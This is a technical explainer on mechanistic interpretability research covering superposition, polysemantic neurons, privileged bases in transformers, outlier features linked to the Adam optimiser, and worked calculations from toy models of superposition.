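Individual weights can mislead, as the neuron for cats and cars can. In the example, the later car detector has a weight of 0.5 from every dog neuron. The essay's glossary describes how to avoid this problem by calculating the weight between two directions instead of two neurons. A car activates each of the four neurons at 0.5, and each activation is multiplied by a weight of 0.5, so the weight from the car direction to the car detector is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

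This calculation works only if the researcher already knows the directions. Even then, the weight from each dog direction to the car detector is 0.5. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes "interference weights" as a central issue for explaining a network's behaviour in general and not just on a particular example.

### How strong is the evidence?

The car circuit is good evidence that the network could represent cars separately from dogs, because it did so one layer earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about why the network then mixed the features. Olah and colleagues wrote that the network did this "presumably" to fit more features into its neurons. They did not count the features in the later layer, measure how many neurons the mixing saved, or test how accurately later layers could recover the car feature. They also did not report how often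 cars and dogs appeared in the same patch.

"Zoom In" (2020) argues that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change. The essay describes no such test for the car circuit, and there was no hand-built version to compare with the original.

The car example, which comes from a single network, is the only case of superposition that the essay explains. Olah and colleagues still called superposition a motif, meaning a pattern that recurs in many circuits, and said they had seen their motifs repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models.

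Finally, a layer can spread its features over shared neurons even when it has no more features than neurons, and the feature directions need not be orthogonal. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents only dogs and cars, with the directions (1, 0.5) for dogs and (0.5, 1) for cars. A later unit with weights of 4/3 and −2/3 gives exactly 1 for a dog and 0 for a car. It also gives 1 when both are present, so no information is lost even if dogs and cars often appear together.

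In 2020, "superposition" meant the spreading of a feature across neurons, and a shortage of neurons was the suggested reason for it. The definition Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 required that there be more features than dimensions. The car circuit may be a case of superposition by that definition, but the essay does not establish this.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Other explanations for polysemantic neurons remain possible. Lawrence Chan sets out three in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

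The first is that a network may have enough dimensions for all its features but not line them up with its neurons. Because networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, training somewhat favours giving each feature its own neuron. Chan argues that this effect can be weak when features are sparse, because misalignment may matter only when two features are active together. If two independent features are each present 1 per cent of the time, exactly one of them is present about 200 times as often as both. Random variation in training, or a penalty on large weights, could then have more influence on which directions represent the features.

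A network may also calculate with combinations that look odd to an observer. To multiply x by y, for example, it can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with several ReLU units. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that responded to both. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, so the network has no need for superposition. Chan accepts that someone could call x + y and x − y the real features, in which case the neurons would not be polysemantic after all. He also doubts that misalignment explains the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

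The second explanation is that some features may not be directions. If every feature were a direction, multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number should make every feature stronger or weaker without changing which features are present. Chan cites Black and colleagues' finding that scaling the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 changed their meaning for later layers. He still thinks directions may account for the vast majority of what networks do, since researchers have had a lot of success using directions to read and change behaviour.

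In the third case, the network has no meaningful features to find. Mathematicians have shown that a network can store data by using ReLUs to extract individual binary digits from its weights or its input. A network that memorised a list of random items in this way might have a neuron for the third digit of an item's number. That neuron would respond to half the items, which would have nothing else in common. Chan considers the published constructions too contrived for training to produce, partly because they often need extremely large or small weights, but he thinks something similar is conceivable if a network has to memorise a lot of random data.

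Chan has no example of any of these in a real network, and he believes superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. He separates polysemanticity from superposition because they call for different remedies. If the features are orthogonal but do not match the neurons, rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this if there are more features than axes.

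Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into a form in which every neuron was pure. They described this as essentially the same problem studied in research on disentangled representations. Chan points out that researchers in that field nearly always assume a small number of important variables, usually far fewer than the network's dimensions. Their methods may therefore solve only this easier case.

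### How pure are the curve detectors?

If superposition is common, even neurons that seem to have one meaning might have others. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested this for ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 and claimed that they are pure, with no meaningful secondary function.

Part of the evidence is that images optimised to activate the neurons always showed curves, even when the researchers added a reward for variety among the images. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond about as strongly to something else, in the way that the neuron for cats and cars responds to both.

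Optimised images reveal less about weak responses, so Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each patch activated one of the neurons, 3b:379. Nearly all the strongest activations came from curves. But strong activations were rare, and the neuron did not fire at all in 89 per cent of cases.

To judge how much the weak activations mattered, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurred, so an activation of 10 that occurs 1 per cent of the time counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs 10 per cent of the time. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

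Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. When they traced which earlier neurons had caused a response, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare.

However, superposition would be easiest to miss in weak responses. A feature spread over 100 neurons may activate each of them only slightly, and researchers looking for each neuron's main meaning could dismiss these activations as noise. The experiments are much stronger evidence against a neuron having a strong second meaning than against it contributing slightly to many other features.

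The study also found a neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but had confusing responses at two other orientations. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. All three responses fit a tilted circle, so the neuron had one meaning even though it had looked polysemantic.

The team found a few neurons that responded to curves in two orientations and called them double curve detectors. These partly filled gaps in the angles that the ten ordinary curve detectors covered. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders, which perform a kind of dictionary learning, to these layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. It describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original Circuits project, which had tried to explain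 the network neuron by neuron.

### Neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers, who included all six from *Curve Detectors*, found neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responded to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of spiders and the word "spider".

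They also estimated how common polysemantic neurons were. They examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent (nine neurons) polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. With such a small sample, the true share of polysemantic neurons in the layer could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 per cent.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a neuron's meaning. Goh and colleagues looked at the images and words that activated each neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measured how each neuron affected the output through later layers, and found that each corresponded to several, often unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The results are not directly comparable because the methods differ, but a neuron that seems to respond to only one concept could still have several effects on the output.

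Goh and colleagues found that CLIP used combinations of neurons, rather than dedicated ones, to represent most of the people and emotions it recognised. For example, it represented jealousy by combining neurons for success and grumpiness, and boredom by combining neurons for relaxation and grumpiness. This is a distributed code in which each item uses only a few neurons. Whether it involves superposition of features depends on whether jealousy is a feature in its own right or a combination of two others. The same question arises for O'Reilly and Busby's scenes.

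Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP had meanings that seemed to be connected by more than chance. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings but otherwise little in common, and to other things associated with each of them. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined", though they had not ruled out coincidence.

Goh and colleagues suggested three possible causes. The neurons might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as when the letters are very large. Or combining the concepts might let the network store them more efficiently, "as in the superposition hypothesis". Olah and colleagues had called superposition a phenomenon in 2020, but Goh and colleagues called it a hypothesis a year later.

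## What is a privileged basis, and why was the concept needed?

The Circuits articles examined image classifiers neuron by neuron, which worked because many of the neurons had a recognisable meaning. The same approach fails for word vectors because a single entry usually means nothing. Word vectors have a direction for gender, for example, but it generally involves many entries. Networks learn both neuron activations and word vectors from data, so the difference needs an explanation.

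A basis is a set of axes for describing a space, and a layer's standard basis has one axis per unit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called a basis privileged if something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Without a privileged basis, there is no particular reason for one entry of a layer's activation vector to mean anything by itself.

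### Why some layers have no special axes

Suppose weights W₁ turn an input x into a layer's activation vector h, and the next weights W₂ multiply h directly, with no ReLU in between. Choose any matrix M that has an inverse. Replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output is then

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The network gives the same output for every input, although the layer's activation vector is now Mh instead of h.

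For example, suppose h is (3, 1) and a unit in the next layer has weights (2, 1), so it computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If M replaces the two activations with their sum and their difference, h becomes (4, 2). Multiplying the weights by M⁻¹ gives (1.5, 0.5), and the unit still computes 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the original pair of numbers over their sum and difference.

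Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to word vectors in *Softmax Linear Units*. Only linear operations surround these vectors, so their axes are arbitrary, and researchers have to find meaningful directions, such as the one for gender, in some other way.

M can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, so it can change the angles between features. For example, one choice of M turns the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), used earlier for dogs and cars, into (1, 0) and (0, 1). But M cannot add dimensions, so features in superposition remain in superposition after any change of axes, though the amount of overlap may change.

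### What a ReLU changes

A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. It maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1). The results differ, so M and M⁻¹ no longer cancel when a ReLU is between them. Reordering the neurons or multiplying each by a positive number could still be undone after the ReLU, but neither operation mixes neurons.

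This explains why the neurons of an image classifier can be special when the entries of a word vector are not. It also fits the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, in which neurons matched far more concepts than randomly rotated axes did. But a ReLU makes it plausible, not certain, that features will line up with neurons, and the neuron that responds to both cats and cars shows that they sometimes don't.

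Olah's comparison of weights to program code also appears in his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, where he likened activations to the computer's memory. Someone who wants to understand a compiled program without its source code first has to divide the memory into variables. This is easier because processors have operations that act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep related information together. Olah thought activation functions had a similar effect, making a feature more likely to occupy one neuron than a random combination of neurons.

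He wrote that dividing activations into understandable parts was arguably the central task of interpretability. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so researchers cannot study them individually. The analogy explains why researchers would like features to line up with neurons, but it is not evidence that features do.

Olah also denied that interpretable neurons conflict with distributed representation. If someone rotated word vectors so that "singular or plural" and "male or female" became axes, he would still call the code distributed because independent properties have different directions. By Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's definition, the rotated code would be local for those properties, although each word would still be a pattern over many units.

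### The residual stream

The concept was especially useful for transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a token's vector. This running sum, called the residual stream, starts as the token's word vector. Besides attention layers, a transformer has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the result to the stream.

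Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that layers read from and write to the stream linearly, which they considered very unusual among neural networks. The argument about M therefore applies, provided every matrix that touches the stream changes to match. The table lists which activations have a privileged basis according to their paper, with the likely reason for each.

| Activations | Privileged basis? | Reason |
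|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | No | Layers read and write it linearly |
| Queries, keys and values in attention | No | The matrices on either side can absorb a change of axes |
| MLP neurons | Yes | An activation function acts on each one |
| Attention patterns | Yes | Each entry refers to a particular token |
| Input tokens | Yes | Each axis stands for one item of vocabulary |

Elhage and colleagues concluded that looking for meaningful "neurons" in the residual stream does not make sense. Instead, they multiplied the matrix with which one layer writes to the stream by the matrix with which a later layer reads from it. The entries of the product, which they called virtual weights, describe how the first layer affects the later one. Changing the stream's axes does not change this product, so researchers can study the connection between the layers without interpreting the stream's individual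 coordinates.

The argument ignores the fact that transformers rescale the stream's vector before each layer reads it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that RMSNorm, a common form of this rescaling, gives equivalent results in any rotated set of axes. The exact symmetry of such a transformer is therefore rotation, and the same rotation has to apply to the word vectors, every layer and the final output. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the more general version for idealised networks without that restriction. Two networks can do exactly the same thing and have streams that are linear transformations of each other, yet have no matching coordinates.

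### What the 2021 paper said about superposition

The residual stream also has to carry information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions in the earlier layers and about 100 times as many in the later ones. The 2021 paper describes these neurons as "somehow communicating in superposition!" It calls the stream a bottleneck and describes such activations as likely to be unusually hard to interpret.

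Counting neurons makes superposition of features likely but does not establish it, because the paper does not measure how many features the stream carries. That number could be far lower than the number of neurons, since many neurons may be inactive for a given token or respond to similar things. The stream can also reuse its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) remove information that earlier layers had written. Different heads can also use separate parts of the stream, because a head often reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions.

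The residual stream's limited number of dimensions also constrains the virtual weights. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that this would hold even if researchers found a perfect set of features, because the connections between those features would still have to pass through the stream. This could create interference weights that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour.

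Elhage and colleagues found most MLP neurons very hard to interpret. These neurons should have been easier to understand, because they have a privileged basis and outnumber the residual stream's dimensions. The exceptions were neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The team's paper therefore concentrated on transformers with no MLP layers. In a note added in 2023, Olah recalled that the team had suspected superposition was why the neurons were hard to interpret.

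### Softmax linear units

In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to make MLP neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function. Theirs, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each activation by a share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax raises e to the power of each activation and divides the results by their total, so the shares add up to 1. Increasing one neuron's activation therefore reduces the other neurons' shares, and the largest activations receive most of the total.

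Suppose a layer of four neurons represents a feature of strength 4. If the feature lies along one axis, the activation vector is (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly over all four neurons, the vector is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length. SoLU then multiplies each value by a quarter, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the vector shrinks to a quarter of its length. SoLU therefore encourages alignment between features and neurons more strongly than an ordinary activation function does.

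The change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With it, every model they tested performed about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

To measure interpretability, the researchers compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They chose 60 neurons from each model and showed evaluators from their own team about 20 passages of text that strongly activated each neuron. The evaluators did not know which model a neuron came from. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

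| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model, with about 50 billion parameters, the difference was about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit was smaller there. One possibility was that a larger model's neurons represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the additional LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its score was about halfway between the other two. The new activation function was therefore probably not responsible for the whole improvement.

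Some neurons had clear roles. In the one-layer model, one responded to base64, which encodes data as apparently random letters and digits. The researchers checked this against the neuron's output weights, which made further mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. In larger models, separate neurons responded to the word *die* in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not in English.

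### Features hidden by the LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to see by hiding others. SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and (2, 1, 0, 1) give the same result. If no feature aligned with a neuron is active, LayerNorm can therefore restore the spread-out features to full strength. The evaluators looked at activations before this step, where such features are easy to miss.

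The same property cancels the competition between neurons. The softmax divides every activation by the same total, and LayerNorm removes any common factor, so the combination is equivalent to applying LayerNorm to x × eˣ. Large activations still gain relative to small ones, but the overall suppression does not reach later layers.

One of the researchers examined a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the pattern after LayerNorm than before. He did not sort the examples blind, so the result could be biased, though the team thought the effect was too striking to be an error.

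The models did worse when the activation function discouraged features spread across neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm let those features through. Elhage and colleagues took this as the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis over other explanations. But they had originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, so some of the recovery could have come from that.

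They later became more pessimistic about the interpretability test because it covered only the strongest activations, and training a model to make those clear may make them an even worse guide to the rest. They referred readers to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which instead used dictionary learning to extract features and examined examples across the whole range of activation.

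### Does the residual stream have favoured axes after all?

If the argument about M is right, no coordinate of the residual stream should stand out. If features have random directions in a stream of d dimensions, each contributes about 1/√d of its strength to any one coordinate. But Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

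They reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test on about 131,000 tokens.

To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which indicates how extreme the largest values in a set are. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. The entries of a vector pointing in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a vector has 1,280 such entries with a standard deviation of 1, changing one entry to 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74. A random rotation would spread the large value over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

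Activations in the model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the original axes were special in some way. A kurtosis of 3 in the original activations would not have proved that the axes were not special, because features whose strengths follow a bell curve could produce that value even if their directions were not random.

The extreme values remained when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that works identically in any rotated axes. LayerNorm had been an obvious possible cause because it handles each coordinate separately. Rotating the finished model also barely affected its predictions, which was evidence against another suggestion, that keeping large and small values in different coordinates might help because computers store numbers with limited precision.

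They then trained two more models in which a fixed random rotation separated the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers computed. One model used the same rotation in every layer, while the other used a separate rotation for each operation that read from or wrote to the stream. Both models predicted text about as well as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own axes |
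|---|---|---|
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Separate rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3 in some layers |

In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values followed the layers' axes rather than the stream's. They nearly disappeared when the layers shared no axes. The models worked equally well in every case, so the effect looked like a by-product of training. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it came from Adam, the method that adjusted the weights, but acknowledged they had not proved this.

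### The role of the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule for changing a network's weights to reduce its error. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the error. Adam also divides each change by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients can move as far as those with large ones.

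Adam depends on the axes, much as a ReLU does. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If two weights have gradients (3, 1), the step is along (1, 1), apart from its sign. Rotating the gradients by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 2.83), and the step is again along (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), a different direction from the original step. Ordinary gradient descent would move along (3, 1) in both cases.

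Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested Adam's role directly by training versions of the language model GPT-2 with different optimisers. They found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp, and about 3 with ordinary gradient descent. This comparison alone was not decisive, because the model trained with gradient descent learned more slowly and made worse predictions.

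They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's rule and so separates the optimiser's axes from the model's. It removed the extreme values without making the model worse. Combined with a change to the attention layers, it lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. That change addressed a separate problem, in which the first token of a text received far too much attention. It did not remove the extreme values by itself.

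The optimiser is probably not the only thing that affects the size of these values. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found the most extreme values in a layer whose activation vectors had become nearly the same for different inputs. Reducing the amount each layer added to the stream made the extreme values smaller. Even so, *S2D* (2026), which draws on several earlier studies, concludes that the size of extreme values is mainly a side effect of methods such as Adam and that the network does not need these values.

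The 2021 argument still holds for the architecture, since researchers can rotate the residual stream of a finished transformer without changing what the model does. Its only mistake was the assumption that training would not make the stream's axes special. The 2021 paper defines a privileged basis in terms of the architecture alone, so the definition would have to include the optimiser to cover axes that become special during training.

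An extreme value also does not show that a coordinate has a meaning. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were extreme whatever the input, and suggested that these coordinates did not correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. Six months after the rotation experiments, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) still argued that there was little reason to expect features to line up with the axes of the residual stream, and used dictionary learning to look for them instead.

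## How did a small trained model make the hypothesis testable in 2022?

To test whether a trained network has more features than dimensions, researchers need to know what its features are, and nobody has a complete list for a real network. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by choosing the features themselves. They generated artificial data from those features, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct it, and read each feature's direction from the weights. They wrote that the hypothesis could be "comfortably dismissed" if such networks could not represent more features than they had dimensions.

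### Four properties of a representation

Elhage and colleagues defined superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions, as part of a list of four properties, each stricter than the one before:

1. Decomposable: the activations break down into features, and the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others.
2. Linear: each feature corresponds to a direction.
3. Not in superposition: the table of dot products between the feature directions, WᵀW, has an inverse.
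4. Aligned with neurons: each feature direction lies along one axis, so each feature has its own neuron. This requires a privileged basis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes four properties a neural network's representations can have: they decompose into features, each feature corresponds to a direction, the features are not in superposition, and each feature aligns with a single neuron. The paper hypothesizes that the first two properties are widespread and the last two hold only sometimes. Two orthogonal features spread over two neurons have the first three properties but not the fourth. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have only the first two.

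The third property needs care in practice. If a network ignores a feature, that feature's direction is zero and WᵀW has no inverse, even if all the other directions are orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured two other quantities. The first is the length of a feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of that direction's squared overlaps with all the others, which shows whether the feature shares its dimension with other features.

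The toy models assume linearity, but a later experiment tested it. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that a small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations but a weighted sum could not. Olah suggested that the transformer might still be using directions, but for a different set of features. Neel Nanda, whose comment appears in the updated web version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, found such directions. The transformer represented each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour" instead of black or white, and changing the activations along these directions changed its moves accordingly.

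### The experiment

Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Otherwise its strength is 0. The network has to squeeze this list into a layer of m units, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and Wᵀh is the list of readouts. The bias b removes interference and can also supply an average value for a feature that the network does not represent.

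Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The set-up assumes that most real features are rare, that they outnumber neurons, and that some are more useful than others. The formula does not directly reward overlap. As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version of the same network by removing the ReLU.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

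In the first experiment, the networks had 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the eleventh counted about 3 per cent as much as the first.

The linear model represented the five most important features in orthogonal directions and ignored the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them, at first by placing pairs in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important kept their own. In the sparsest data, all the features shared dimensions. Some of the interference was then positive, and the network learned negative biases to remove it. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

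The loss of the linear model explains why it never uses superposition. For a slightly simplified version, the loss is proportional to

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear model, the additional interference always costs at least as much as the additional features save.

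With a ReLU, negative interference causes errors only when two or more features are active together. If 20 features are each independently active 1 per cent of the time, two or more are active together in fewer than 2 per cent of inputs.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the network has two equally important features, one hidden dimension and no bias.

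The model can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = (1, 0). The output for the second feature is then always 0, so the squared error is x₂². The second feature is active with probability p, and the average of x² for a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The average squared error is therefore p/3.

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). The hidden unit then holds x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right.

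Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². If their strengths are 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is too low by 0.2. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two strengths. Call it s. The probability that both strengths exceed s is (1 − s)², so s has probability density 2(1 − s), and the average of s² is

∫ 2s²(1 − s) ds = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

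with the integral running from 0 to 1. There are two such errors, so the average cost is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature adds 0.033 to the loss, while storing both features adds 0.0033. The second figure is p times the first, so the advantage of superposition grows in proportion to how rare the features are.

The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and each feature would cause an error in the other's output whenever it was active. The loss would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature, however sparse the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same arrangement for features that are either 0 or 1, and shows that even the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance at any level of sparsity.

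These formulas make superposition look better whenever p is below 1 because the comparison leaves out other options. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly and found that the best weights are sometimes about (0.71, 0.71). Both features then have the same direction, and both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂. The resulting loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability p | One feature dropped | Opposite directions | Same direction |
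|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |

With these fixed weights and a bias allowed, opposite directions are best only when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The bias lets a network that drops the second feature output that feature's average value, p/2, instead of 0, which reduces its loss to p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the loss from storing both features is still about nine times lower.

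Whether storing both features is better also depends on their importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip/3, while storing both gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when p is below about 0.18. Less important features in a network can therefore remain unrepresented until the data are quite sparse.

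### Sharp changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a grid of sparsity and importance values. A network could ignore the second feature, give it the only dimension, or store it opposite the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp, and the researchers called the change from one to another a phase change. They trained ten networks for each point on the grid and discarded the worst before averaging, because training did not always find the best solution.

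"Toy Models of Superposition" then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature received, it divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps between that vector's direction and every feature's vector, including its own. For two unit vectors in opposite directions, this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three unit vectors at 120 degrees, the overlap between any two is −0.5, so it gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

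The values clustered at a few fractions rather than varying smoothly with sparsity. These fractions matched regular shapes, including opposite pairs (1/2), triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5). Many of the shapes are also solutions to the classic physics problem of how electrons repelling one another arrange themselves on a sphere. A network could combine several such shapes in orthogonal parts of its space, so features in one shape did not interfere with those in another.

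A feature's frequency also affected the arrangement. With five features in a plane, each active 5 per cent of the time, the best solution was a regular pentagon. Making one feature slightly rarer distorted the pentagon. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

Correlations between features also affected how the networks arranged them. The networks kept correlated features orthogonal where possible, and tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together. If two correlated features had to share a single dimension, a network could represent their sum and discard the difference. One direction then represented both features, so a researcher who examined only the network would not find the original pair.

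The overlaps also made the networks easier to disrupt with small changes to the input. Elhage and colleagues calculated changes that would exploit the interference between features. As superposition increased, the damage from these changes more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explained similar weaknesses in real networks, for which other theories existed.

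### Why some features share dimensions and others do not

A month after the toy models appeared, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offered a more general explanation of the three outcomes. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They treated a layer's dimensions as a limited budget and defined the capacity Cᵢ of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

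Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's capacity is the same quantity as the fraction in the 2022 experiments. It lies between 0 and 1, and its total over all the features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the triangle, for example, three features each have a capacity of 2/3, which together uses up both dimensions.

The best way to divide the budget depends on how much slightly more capacity would reduce each feature's error. If two features share dimensions and extra capacity would reduce one's error more than the other's, moving some capacity to that feature lowers the total error. At the optimum, extra capacity must therefore reduce error equally for all features that share dimensions. A feature receives a full dimension if, when it already has nearly a full dimension, extra capacity would still reduce its error by more than this common rate.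 It receives nothing if even the first bit of capacity would reduce its error by less than that rate.

Features also share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the previous one. It can then make sense to give many features part of a dimension each. With increasing returns, the network does best to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to another, so no features share.

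Scherlis and colleagues calculated when returns diminish using a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, so a neuron that responds to both x₁ and x₂ also produces a multiple of x₁x₂. The interference consists of these products, which are not part of the correct answer.

The result depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that researchers later applied to the residual stream. Features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For example, suppose a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values all have the same size and are equally likely to be positive or negative. Its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing is possible only when p is below 1/3.

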